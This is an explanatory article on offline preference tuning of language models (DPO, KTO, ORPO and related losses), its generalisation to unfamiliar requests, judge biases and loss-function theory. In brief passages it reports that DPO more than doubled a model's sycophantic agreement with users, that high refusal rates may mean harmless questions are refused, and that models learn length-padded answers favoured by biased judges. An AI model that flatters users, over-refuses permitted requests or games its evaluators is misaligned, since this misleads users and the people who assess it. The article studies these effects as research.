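# Offline preference optimisation on small datasets and generalisation to open-ended requests

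## What does offline preference optimisation do, and what must it generalise to?

Offline preference optimisation tunes a language model on a fixed set of judgements about which of two answers is better. Each item in the set is a preference pair, which contains a prompt, the answer a judge preferred (the chosen answer) and the other answer (the rejected answer). Training makes the chosen answers more likely relative to the rejected ones. "Offline" means that no new answers or judgements are added during training. Such sets often hold between a few thousand and some tens of thousands of pairs, but the tuned model has to answer whatever people type.

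### From a pretrained model to preference pairs

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the prompt and the text so far. Multiplying these along an answer gives the probability of the whole answer:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the answer and $\theta$ denotes the model's weights. In *Large Language Model Post-Training*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) treat the model as a policy, which in reinforcement learning means a rule for choosing an action in each situation. The situation is the text so far, and the action is the next token.

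Pretraining fits these probabilities to a very large body of text, so the model learns what people write, not what a user would want to read. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half the population holds. A good assistant should know about the misconception but not assert it in half of its answers.

The usual first correction is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect prompts with good answers and train the model to imitate those answers by minimising $-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ on each example. After SFT, the model replies to requests instead of just continuing them. But someone has to write the good answers, and imitation doesn't show the model what a worse answer looks like. Rafailov and colleagues note that people often find it easier to compare two answers than to write an expert one. So developers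 sample two answers to the same prompt from the SFT model and ask a person (or, now often, another language model) to pick the better one.

To turn such picks into something a computer can optimise, most methods assume the Bradley–Terry model of choice, which dates from 1952. It supposes that every answer has a hidden score, its reward $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of one answer beating another depends on the difference between their scores:

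$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. An answer whose reward is one unit higher wins about 73% of comparisons, and one whose reward is two units higher wins about 88%. Adding the same amount to both scores does not change these probabilities. The model also assumes that each answer has a single score, and therefore that all answers to a prompt fall into one ranking, which may be false. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, point out that when no such ranking exists, for instance because preferences are circular, maximising a reward is not quite the right formulation.

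### The reward problem, and how DPO avoids it

The older way to use preference pairs is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first train a separate reward model to predict the judges' picks. They then tune the policy to earn high reward without moving too far from where it began:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

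The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before preference tuning, normally the SFT model. The KL divergence is the average, over the policy's own answers, of $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as those probabilities diverge, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalises it. Without this penalty, the policy could shift towards answers on which the reward model was never accurate, or collapse onto one high-scoring answer.

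Solving the problem this way takes a lot of computing, because the policy must keep generating new answers during training. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, cites a project that used 4.9 petaflop/s-days of computing for SFT and 60 for reinforcement learning. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), the report on a family of fully open models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes a more recent reinforcement-learning run for a 32-billion-parameter model, in which 20 machines generated answers and 8 used them to train the model.

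Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which reaches the same target without a reward model or any sampling. The derivation takes four steps, in the same order as *Lecture 6* of the RLHF Book.

**Solve the reward problem on paper.** For a single prompt, some algebra turns the objective into

$$\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi^*\big), \qquad \pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

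where $Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. $Z(x)$ does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence cannot go below zero, so the best policy is $\pi^*$ itself. In words, it is the reference model with each answer's probability scaled up or down according to its reward. The formula is useless as it stands, since computing $Z(x)$ means summing over every possible answer.

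**Turn the formula round.** Taking logarithms and rearranging expresses the reward through the optimal policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

**Put it into the Bradley–Terry model.** That model needs only the difference in reward between the chosen answer $y_w$ and the rejected answer $y_l$:

$$\Big[\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)\Big] - \Big[\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)\Big]$$

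Both answers respond to the same prompt, so the term $\beta \log Z(x)$, which nobody can compute, is the same in both brackets and cancels.

**Read off the loss.** Replace the unknown $\pi^*$ with the policy in training and ask it to make the recorded picks as probable as possible:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(\beta \rho)\big], \qquad \rho = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

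The margin $\rho$ is how much more the policy has raised the chosen answer's log-probability than the rejected one's, relative to the reference model. An answer's implicit reward is $\beta \log (\pi_\theta / \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, a score computed without a separate reward model.

A small example shows the arithmetic. Training starts with the policy equal to the reference model, so every margin is zero and the loss on each pair is $\log 2$, about 0.69. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1, and that after some training the chosen answer's log-probability has gone from −40 to −35 while the rejected one's has gone from −42 to −47. The margin is 10, $\beta\rho$ is 1, and the loss has fallen to 0.31. (It would be 0.31 as well if the chosen answer had dropped to −45 and the rejected one to −57, since the loss fixes the difference between the two and not the level of either.)

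Each training step pushes the chosen answer's log-probability up and the rejected one's down, weighted by $\sigma(-\beta\rho)$. This weight is 0.5 at the start and 0.27 in the example, so pairs the policy already orders correctly affect the update less. When Rafailov and colleagues removed the weight, the model's text could degenerate.

They also prove that, under mild conditions, each reward function has a policy that expresses it, up to a shift that depends only on the prompt and does not affect the choice between responses. The change of variables therefore loses nothing important, but the proof does not show whether a few thousand pairs are enough to find the right policy.

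### One family of losses

DPO belongs to a larger family of methods. Tang and colleagues observe that telling the chosen answer from the rejected one is a binary classification problem, for which statisticians have long had many loss functions. Any of them can replace DPO's logistic loss, giving the general form $\mathbb{E}[f(\beta\rho)]$. Two well-known alternatives, IPO (identity preference optimisation) and SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration), differ from DPO mainly in their choice of $f$.

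| Method | $f(\beta\rho)$ | Effect as the margin grows |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | $\log(1 + e^{-\beta\rho})$ | The push weakens but never stops |
| SLiC | $\max(0,\, 1 - \beta\rho)$ | The push stops once $\beta\rho$ reaches 1 |
| IPO | $(\beta\rho - 1)^2$ | The loss pulls the margin back if $\beta\rho$ exceeds 1 |

The original SLiC also adds an imitation term. The differences in shape between the loss functions matter most when the labels are clean. If every judge picks the same answer in a pair, DPO can keep lowering its loss by widening the margin without limit, which was a main reason for proposing IPO.

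The choice of $f$ seems to matter less in practice than one might expect. Tang and colleagues compared several members of the family on a controlled task and on summarisation, and found similar results once they had tuned $\beta$ separately for each. They also found that offline losses and the KL penalty in the reward problem restrain the policy in the same way at the exact optimum, but generally not during real training. The KL penalty averages over answers the policy writes, whereas an offline loss uses only the answers in the dataset. Almost any function that slopes downwards at zero pushes the margin in the right direction, which left room for later automated searches for new losses.

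KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimisation), ORPO (odds-ratio preference optimisation) and SimPO (simple preference optimisation) are three other common methods that do not take this form. *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (2026) gives the losses for KTO and ORPO. SimPO is closely related to DPO.

| Method | Data | Reference model | What changes from DPO |
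|---|---|---|---|
| KTO | Single answers marked good or bad | Yes | No need for two answers to the same prompt |
| ORPO | Preference pairs | No | Adds a term comparing the odds of the two answers to the SFT loss, so one stage does both jobs |
| SimPO | Preference pairs | No | Scores an answer by its average log-probability per token and asks the chosen one to lead by a set amount |

### A few thousand pairs and an open-ended world

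Many experiments share the recipe that Lu, Chan and colleagues (2024) use in *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models*. They start from gemma-7b, a pretrained Google model with about 7 billion parameters, apply SFT on roughly 10,000 examples, and then tune on 7,000 preference pairs from the Argilla DPO Mix. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) used a far smaller set to tune OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini through the company's commercial DPO service. It had 219 questions, each in both answer orders, for a total of 438 pairs. At the large end, Ettinger and colleagues used 200,000 prompts for one model and 259,922 for another. Of these, 32,778 and 22,303 respectively came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which a language model rated the answers of many others.

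Even the largest of these datasets is tiny compared with what users send. Ettinger and colleagues used WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, which they describe as containing ambiguous requests, switches of language, abrupt changes of topic and political debates. Role-play was so common that one fictional character, Natsuki, appeared 1,284 times in a sample of 57,819 prompts. They limited WildChat to 35% of the preference data, suggesting in a footnote that anyone who had read its prompts for a month would do the same. The limit is understandable, but it moves the training prompts further from actual use.

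The generalisation gap is the drop in answer quality between prompts like those in training and prompts unlike them. If $Q(\pi, P)$ stands for the average quality of a policy's answers to prompts from a source $P$, the gap is

$$Q(\pi, P_{\mathrm{train}}) - Q(\pi, P_{\mathrm{use}})$$

Some of that drop may occur because the new prompts are harder. A more careful comparison therefore includes the SFT model and measures how much of the improvement from preference tuning remains on the new prompts.

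The more obvious source of the gap is prompt shift, a difference between the prompts in the training data and those the model receives in use. If the preference pairs cover only algebra, Python and safety, they contain no judgements about how to console someone or plan a wedding. Any improvement on those requests has to come from something the model learned incidentally from the pairs, such as a clearer structure or a politer tone.

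Response shift is the difference between the answers in the training data and those that the tuned policy produces. In the procedure that Rafailov and colleagues first outline, the reference model writes both answers in every pair, so there is no such difference when training starts. But they expected practitioners to reuse public datasets, as practitioners now do. Two models from Alibaba's Qwen family, rather than Olmo itself, wrote the answers in much of Olmo 3's preference data. Zhao and colleagues explain why this matters at the level of tokens. Each token that the policy writes becomes part of the text it continues from, so one different word early on can lead into passages that no training answer contains. The training pairs may therefore cover partial answers that the policy never produces and omit some that it produces constantly.

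Response shift can therefore do harm even on the training prompts. It also grows during training, because the policy changes while the preference pairs stay fixed. Unfamiliar prompts make it worse, since the policy's answers then resemble nothing in the data. Collecting more varied prompts helps with prompt shift but does not reduce response shift if another model writes the answers.

### Scoring answers that have no answer key

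A request for advice has no correct answer to check against, so researchers usually measure the gap by having a strong language model judge the replies. Lu and colleagues used two tests of this kind. In MT-Bench, the tested model answers open-ended questions over several turns, and OpenAI's GPT-4 grades its replies out of 10. In AlpacaEval 2, the tested model answers single-turn requests, and a judge model chooses between each answer and a comparison answer. The score is a win rate, the share of prompts on which the judge prefers the tested model's answer.

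A win rate means little unless we know what the model was compared with. The DPO model that Lu and colleagues trained on the 7,000 Argilla pairs beat the SFT model it started from on 78.7% of prompts, but beat GPT-4 on 11.2%.

The best-known flaw of such judges is that they favour long answers. AlpacaEval 2 therefore also reports a length-controlled win rate, a statistical estimate of what the score would be if both answers were equally long. It correlates at 0.98 with Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote between the answers of anonymous models. For the same DPO model, length control lowers the win rate against the SFT starting point from 78.7% to 63.3%, which removes more than half of its lead over 50%. Judges also tend to favour answers because of their position in the comparison or their resemblance to the judge's own text, and length control corrects neither bias.

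Length bias also affects training, because the preference labels often come from judges that favour longer answers. In Olmo 3's unfiltered pairs, a fifth of the chosen answers were more than 500 tokens longer than the rejected ones. A model tuned on such pairs learns to write longer answers, which a judge with the same bias then scores higher. Ettinger and colleagues limited the difference to 100 tokens in their chat data. They accepted lower scores on some benchmarks because their own readers almost always preferred the model with shorter answers.

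Small differences between scores are unreliable. Lu and colleagues tested both their own DPO model and the official one, which was trained with the same recipe. The two scored 7.89 and 7.81 respectively on MT-Bench, a larger gap than between DPO and SLiC (7.89 and 7.88). Their length-controlled win rates against GPT-4 were 12.8% and 14.7%. A gain of one or two percentage points in win rate from a new loss is therefore within the range that two runs of the old loss can produce.

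Some changes do not show up in these scores. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct doubled its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 during DPO. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that its rate of sycophantic agreement, which means endorsing what the user says because the user says it, more than doubled at the same stage.

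### Where the method stands now

Offline preference tuning remains a normal part of language model training, usually as the middle stage of three. *WildTrace* (2026) describes the typical current recipe as SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. Olmo 3 follows that order, and the Allen Institute published scores after every stage, so we can see what each one contributed. The scores here are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in per cent. The Instruct models answer directly, and the Think models write out their reasoning first.

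| Model | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 Instruct 7B | 21.8 | 43.3 | 40.9 |
| Olmo 3.1 Instruct 32B | 42.2 | 69.7 | 59.8 |
| Olmo 3 Think 7B | 43.9 | 50.6 | 52.1 |
| Olmo 3 Think 32B | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 |

DPO improved open-ended chat more than reinforcement learning did in all four models, and in three of them reinforcement learning reversed part of DPO's gain. DPO also made both Think models slightly worse at following precise instructions on IFBench, a test that the team had kept out of development. The larger model's score fell from 37.0 to 34.4. DPO lowered the 32-billion-parameter Instruct model's safety score from 92.1 to 88.9.

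The purpose of this stage has also changed somewhat. Developers used to think of preference tuning mainly as a way to match human taste, and according to Ettinger and colleagues, most of the recent open projects to build reasoning models left it out. Ettinger's team kept it because further SFT on answers from the large Qwen model made Olmo 3 Think worse, while preference tuning that paired the same answers with much weaker ones from a small Qwen model made it better. It is not clear how widely this method works. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) reports consistently low results for a 1-billion-parameter Olmo 2 model when other pairs of models wrote the answers.

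It is harder to establish how the makers of the largest closed models use preference pairs, though OpenAI sells DPO to its customers as a service. As of October 2026, *Large Language Models* still lists the evidence on DPO's generalisation to new requests as "preliminary". That entry repeats a limitation from the original 2023 paper, so it does not account for experiments others have run since.

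## How well do preference-tuned models handle requests unlike their training data?

In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, first released in January 2026, Constantinos Karouzos, Xingwei Tan and Nikolaos Aletras tuned models on one kind of request, for which they had preference pairs, and tested them on another, for which they had none. Earlier studies had mostly examined one tuning method at a time. Karouzos et al. trained the same two models with SFT and five preference methods, so the methods can be compared under the same conditions.

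### The experiments

In each experiment, a source domain supplies the preference pairs. A target domain supplies only prompts and some existing answers that nobody has compared.

| Task | Source domain | Target domain |
|---|---|---|
| Summarisation | Informal Reddit posts | CNN and Daily Mail news articles |
| Answering questions | Reddit's AskEngineers forum | Reddit's AskCulinary forum |
| Safety | Prompts about cybercrime | Prompts about violence and physical harm |

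The Reddit summaries have 92,000 preference pairs, about 13 times as many as the 7,000 in Lu and colleagues' recipe. If tuning on them does not generalise to news, having too few pairs is unlikely to be the main reason.

The two models are the pretrained versions of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and the Allen Institute's OLMo-3-7B. Three of the preference methods, DPO, KTO and ORPO, are offline. The other two, PPO (proximal policy optimisation) and GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), are forms of reinforcement learning. PPO is the traditional algorithm for RLHF. GRPO samples several answers to the same prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

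For summaries and questions, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose between the model's answer and a human one, either the reference summary or the reply Reddit users had preferred. Karouzos and colleagues checked this judge against five volunteers, using 60 pairs of answers from each forum. Excluding ties, individual volunteers agreed with the judge on 62% to 78% of the engineering pairs and 62% to 80% of the cooking pairs. They agreed with one another on 69% of the engineering pairs and 77% of the cooking pairs. The judge is therefore about as reliable as another volunteer, which is a low standard because the volunteers often disagreed. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was between 0.22 and 0.55. The volunteers were not required to know about engineering or cooking, and they did not rate any summaries.

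### From Reddit posts to news articles

The largest effects appeared in summarisation. The table gives Llama's win rates (%) after training only on Reddit data. Each offline method has two values because the team ran it on both the pretrained model and a model that had first gone through SFT on Reddit summaries.

| Training on Reddit data | Reddit | News | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (pretrained model) | 45.0 | 16.0 | 29.0 |
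| SFT | 59.6 | 36.1 | 23.5 |
| DPO, two runs | 89.9 and 85.2 | 58.1 and 38.3 | 31.8 and 46.9 |
| KTO, two runs | 79.0 and 81.1 | 41.0 and 51.1 | 38.0 and 30.0 |
| ORPO, two runs | 64.2 and 61.0 | 47.6 and 35.3 | 16.6 and 25.7 |
| PPO | 44.3 | 59.7 | −15.4 |
| GRPO | 62.6 | 58.8 | 3.8 |

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that offline methods do best on familiar requests and transfer poorly. The gaps between Reddit and news scores support this, since even the smaller DPO gap is about eight times GRPO's. But DPO's better run did nearly as well on news as the online methods, winning 58.1% of comparisons, against 58.8% for GRPO and 59.7% for PPO. Its gap is larger mainly because it did much better on Reddit.

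The stronger evidence against the offline methods is how much their results vary. The team also ran each method after SFT on news, or on news and Reddit together, while still using only Reddit preference data. Across these starting points, PPO and GRPO scored between 58% and 63% on news, while DPO scored between 38% and 69%. A developer who can't score news summaries could easily pick a bad DPO run without noticing.

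This advantage of reinforcement learning did not appear in OLMo. After training on Reddit data only, its news score was 41.7% with PPO, 42.8% with GRPO and 40.1% or 41.7% with DPO, all close to the pretrained model's 39.1%. One of the two ORPO runs reached 54.0%, the highest score in that comparison.

### Why a small gap can be a bad sign

Llama had a 29-point gap between Reddit and news summaries before tuning, perhaps because news is harder for this model to summarise in the expected style. The reference summaries also differ, since the judge compares Reddit summaries with ones written by Reddit users and news summaries with ones published by a newspaper.

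The gains over the pretrained model are therefore more informative. DPO's better run gained 44.9 points on Reddit and 42.1 on news, so nearly all of the improvement carried over, even though its scores on the two differed by 31.8 points. The other run gained 40.2 points on Reddit and 22.3 on news. Most of that news gain did not require preference pairs, since SFT on Reddit summaries alone came within 2.2 points of the run's news score.

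The gap between Reddit and news win rates can also shrink because training failed. PPO's gap was negative, but its Reddit score was slightly below the pretrained model's and 15 points below the SFT model's. DPO on Reddit data barely changed OLMo, so the gap was only about one point in either direction. Running DPO after SFT on both domains raised OLMo's win rates to 87.8% on Reddit and 66.9% on news. The gap grew to 20.9 points, but the model was far better at both tasks.

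Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *METIS-SPECS*, propose a measure that avoids this trap. They start with the gain over an untuned model on tasks like those in training, $G_{\mathrm{in}}$, and the gain on tasks unlike them, $G_{\mathrm{out}}$. With their usual weighting, the combined score is

$$\Gamma = \frac{5\, G_{\mathrm{in}}\, G_{\mathrm{out}}}{4\, G_{\mathrm{in}} + G_{\mathrm{out}}}$$

When both gains are positive, $\Gamma$ is low if either of them is low, and it gives more weight to the gain on unfamiliar tasks. For the Llama summaries, with win rates as fractions, $\Gamma$ is 0.43 for the better DPO run, 0.33 for GRPO, 0.25 for the other DPO run and slightly below zero for PPO. The gaps suggest quite a different order. PPO's result may understate its usefulness to someone who only needs news summaries, since its news score was the highest in the table. The right measure depends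 on whether the developer still cares about the original task.

Chen and colleagues used their measure to compare DPO with SFT on a model that handles both images and text, giving each method the same amount of data. They trained the model on one answer format and tested generalisation on another. SFT learned the training format faster, but DPO did better on the unfamiliar one. Adding an SFT term to the DPO loss worked best overall. These results concern a change of format and may not carry over to a change of subject.

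### From engineering to cooking

The question-answering experiment seems more encouraging. Most of the gaps were within a few points of zero, and Karouzos and colleagues describe helpfulness as largely unaffected by the change of domain. They suggest that qualities such as clarity and directness carry over more easily than the conventions of news writing.

But Llama's gains suggest that tuning on engineering questions hardly improved its cooking answers, though it did not harm them. The pretrained model won 54.6% of engineering comparisons and 61.4% of cooking ones. Two DPO runs on engineering pairs raised the engineering score to 60.7% and 64.0%, but the cooking score only to 61.5% and 62.0%. With OLMo, DPO changed each score by less than one percentage point.

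The judge also missed some differences that a cook would notice. One user asked whether the vegetables under a roasting turkey serve any purpose, and whether string beans would do instead. The Llama model trained only on engineering pairs answered that vegetables keep the meat from sticking, soak up fat and prevent smoke and flare-ups. Models also trained on cooking answers discussed stock, gravy and the French mirepoix. According to the paper, automated judges often rate the engineering style as equally helpful, and win rates may reward confident, well-organised explanations too much. If so, the gap on this task is small partly because the judge misses these differences.

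### Training on the new domain

Developers often have plenty of text from their target domain, even when they have no preference data for it. The simplest way to use that text is SFT. Llama's news win rate was 57.3% after SFT on both Reddit and news summaries, compared with 36.1% after SFT on Reddit alone. Karouzos and colleagues then applied DPO with the Reddit pairs to the model trained on both, which raised its win rate to 68.5%, Llama's highest news score without machine-written training data. So preferences learned on Reddit did help with news once the model had been trained on news summaries.

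The order of training also mattered. SFT on news followed by SFT on Reddit gave a news score of 56.4%, but the reverse order gave only 35.2%. The paper attributes the lower score to the late switch to news, which it says erased some of the summarising skill learned on Reddit. That is hard to reconcile with the 54.9% reached by SFT on news alone. The low score may be a quirk of one run.

The largest improvement came from pseudo-labelling, which means creating preference pairs for the target domain without human judgements. A much larger model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, wrote three answers to each target prompt. Each of these was labelled as chosen and the original human answer as rejected, without anyone comparing the two. In a check of 200 pairs, GPT-5-nano preferred the large model's answer in 96.5% of the news cases and 97.5% of the cooking cases.

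After SFT on these machine-written news summaries, Llama reached a win rate of 83.37% on news and OLMo reached 70.5%. For Llama, a tenth of the data worked about as well as the full set. Its win rate with the smaller set was 83.7% after SFT, compared with 83.37% on the full set, and 77.1% after DPO, compared with 78.5%.

SFT, which doesn't use the rejected answers, did as well as any preference method. KTO reached 83.0%, ORPO 82.4%, GRPO 80.2% and DPO 78.5%. The improvement evidently came from training on good answers rather than from preference tuning itself.

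The test also suits this method unusually well. The rejected answers in training were human news summaries, and the test compared the model's summaries with other human news summaries, using the same judge, GPT-5-nano. The model therefore learned to write like a teacher whose summaries this judge already rated above human ones. It also won 95.7% of comparisons on Reddit posts, although its tuning data contained only news. Much of the benefit probably comes from the teacher's general writing style, which people might not rate as highly as GPT-5-nano does.

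For safety, the team scored answers with OpenAI's moderation model. They report that pseudo-labelling produced near-perfect refusal rates across the categories of harm, and that KTO struck the best balance among methods without machine-written data. But a high refusal rate alone is not enough to recommend a method, because the model may also be refusing harmless questions about locks or kitchen knives.

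### The cost in variety

Pseudo-labelling also made the summaries much more alike. Karouzos and colleagues generated 16 summaries for each of 500 news articles and used sentence embeddings, which represent texts as lists of numbers, to score how much the summaries of each article differed in meaning. A score near zero means the 16 summaries are almost identical in meaning. The figures are for Llama.

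| Training | SFT | DPO | KTO | ORPO | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit only | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.35 |
| SFT on news, then Reddit preferences | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Pseudo-labelled news | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

The middle row of the SFT column shows the model after SFT on news alone. Preference tuning from that starting point did not reduce variety. With Reddit data only, DPO roughly halved variety, PPO reduced it slightly more, and KTO barely changed it. So preference tuning does not always make a model repetitive, and using reinforcement learning is no guarantee against it.

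After pseudo-labelling, variety collapsed as much under SFT as under the offline preference methods, which again suggests that the teacher's text was the cause. Word choice also narrowed, with a length-corrected measure of distinct word sequences falling from 0.86 to 0.51 for SFT.

Some of this loss may be harmless. A user who wants a summary needs only one good version, and 16 summaries of the same article should not contradict one another. The pseudo-labelled models did produce fewer contradictions. Sameness across summaries of different articles is harder to defend. The pseudo-labelled DPO model used the same template for articles on food trends, holidays on Greek islands and football rules, first saying what the article discussed and then reporting what the author argued or advised. A user would notice this after reading three summaries, but the measurements above would not detect it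 because they compare only summaries of the same article.

### An earlier finding about RLHF

Karouzos and colleagues took much of their method from a 2024 study by Kirk and colleagues, *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. That study compared SFT, RLHF and best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes several answers and a reward model picks one. It found that RLHF generalised better than SFT, especially on inputs very different from the training data, but made answers much less varied. *RLHF Deciphered*, a survey from the same year, also credits RLHF models with impressive generalisation to new prompts, but notes that they concentrate their probability on the most likely answers, and that those probabilities may no longer reflect how often the model is right.

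The 2026 results support part of this. When Llama was trained only on Reddit data, PPO beat SFT on news by 23.6 points, though its outputs were less than half as varied as SFT's. But on cooking questions, PPO did worse than SFT, by 2 points in Llama and 6 in OLMo. The advantage of RLHF depends on the task. It also shrinks when developers can use text from the new domain, since SFT on both Reddit and news came within 2.4 points of PPO's news score without any preference data.

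The Sheffield study mainly adds a comparison between changing the loss and changing the data. It concludes that the choice of adaptation strategy matters more than the choice of loss, and OLMo's news scores support this. With Reddit data only, the score ranged from about 40% to 54% depending on the preference method, compared with 40% to 72% when the data varied and the method was always DPO. All of these results come from English-language tests of models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the study warns that larger models, other languages and reasoning tasks such as coding may behave differently.

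### Why accuracy on held-out pairs is a poor substitute

Generating and judging answers for every domain takes a lot of work. An easier check is ranking accuracy, the share of held-out preference pairs for which the tuned model ranks the chosen answer above the rejected one. It measures whether a model can tell two given answers apart, but a high value is easy to mistake for evidence that the model will write good answers.

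One problem is that DPO's implicit reward can rank a pair correctly even when the policy is still more likely to generate the rejected answer. A pair counts as correct whenever the margin is above zero. Suppose the reference model gives the chosen answer a log-probability of −60 and the rejected answer −40, and training moves them to −55 and −45. The chosen answer has gained 5 and the rejected answer has lost 5, so the margin is 10 and the pair counts as correct. But the policy is still about 22,000 times more likely to generate the rejected answer than the chosen one. Ranking the two answers by their probability under the policy would reveal the error, but would also tend to favour shorter answers, because every extra token lowers the probability.

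A model can correctly give the chosen answer a higher probability than the rejected one, yet it may write neither. For example, the chosen and rejected answers might each start with a probability of 2%, while a third answer, absent from the data, has 10%. After training, the chosen answer might have 1%, the rejected answer 0.1% and the third answer 60%. This pair would count as a success under both kinds of ranking accuracy, but the user would usually receive the third answer, which no judge has seen.

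Held-out pairs also tend to come from the same source as the training pairs, so they share its prompts, writers and judges' habits. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) examines transfer to other preference datasets in weak-to-strong learning, where a capable model learns from a weaker model's preference labels. The capable models could appear successful on pairs like those in training but fail to transfer to other datasets. The paper presents evidence that tuning can pull a model's internal features towards those of the source domain, at the expense of more general ones. The experiments used reward models, but a DPO policy ranks pairs with an implicit reward learned from the same kind of labels, so it may well fail in the same way. Testing on pairs from a second dataset would help to detect this failure, but detecting the case of the third answer would still require reading or scoring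 what the model writes.

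## Why can a model fit every preference pair and still behave badly elsewhere?

Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers, A, B and C. The dataset has one preference pair for it, in which a judge chose A over B. Nobody has judged C. The table shows the reference model and two policies that DPO could produce, with $\beta$ set to 0.1.

| | A | B | C | Margin $\rho$ | DPO loss | KL from reference |
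|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Steady policy | 0.72 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 2.20 | 0.589 | 0.29 |
| Runaway policy | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 2.20 | 0.589 | 1.18 |

Both policies rank the pair correctly, making A nine times as likely as B. The reference model gave A and B equal probability, so both margins are $\log 9$ and the losses are identical. But the runaway policy produces C nine times out of ten, and the loss would be the same whether C was an excellent answer or nonsense.

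The same thing happens with any number of answers, because the DPO loss depends only on ratios between the probabilities of answers in the dataset. Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) prove in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* that if a policy minimises the loss, so does any policy made by multiplying the probabilities of all the listed answers to a prompt by one factor and spreading the remainder over the unlisted answers in any way. In the example, a factor of one eighth turns the steady policy into the runaway one. Disagreement between judges doesn't prevent this. If one judge prefers A and another prefers B, the loss is lowest when A and B keep their original proportions, whatever the probability of C.

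The two outcomes have equal losses, but they are not necessarily equally likely. If each answer had its own adjustable score, gradient descent would raise A's score, lower B's by the same amount and leave C's unchanged. Once A was nine times as likely as B, the probabilities would be about 0.78, 0.09 and 0.13, so C would have become less likely. A language model instead computes all the scores with the same weights, so an update based on A and B also changes C's score, by an amount that depends on how the network represents the three answers.

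Kim and colleagues found that a single training step on one pair made the chosen answer more likely and the rejected one less likely. Most other answers hardly changed, but one close in meaning to the chosen answer became noticeably more likely. After a step on many pairs at once, many of the chosen answers became less likely.

### Answers that nobody compared

RLHF has a version of the same problem, since training a reward model on that one pair doesn't determine how it scores C either. But RLHF's KL penalty applies to whatever the policy generates. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the penalty is about 0.03 for the steady policy and 0.12 for the runaway one. If the reward model scores A 0.22 above B, matching the margin in the table, RLHF favours the steady policy unless the reward model scores C at least 0.1 above A.

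Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) prove in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* that every policy RLHF can find from a set of pairs also minimises the DPO loss, but that some policies that minimise the DPO loss can't be found by RLHF. Their counterexample also has three answers, but its reference model gives the unjudged one a probability of exactly zero. RLHF can never produce that answer, because the penalty for departing from the reference model would be infinite. A policy that produces it 90% of the time can still minimise the DPO loss. The proof shows that DPO permits such a policy, but real language models almost never assign a probability of exactly zero, so it doesn't show how often this happens in practice.

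They also trained small networks on an artificial task with eight prompts and eight answers, using preference pairs that covered only some of the prompt-answer combinations. DPO raised the probability of one answer that the pairs didn't cover from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also overrated such answers, but the KL penalty stopped PPO from exploiting the error.

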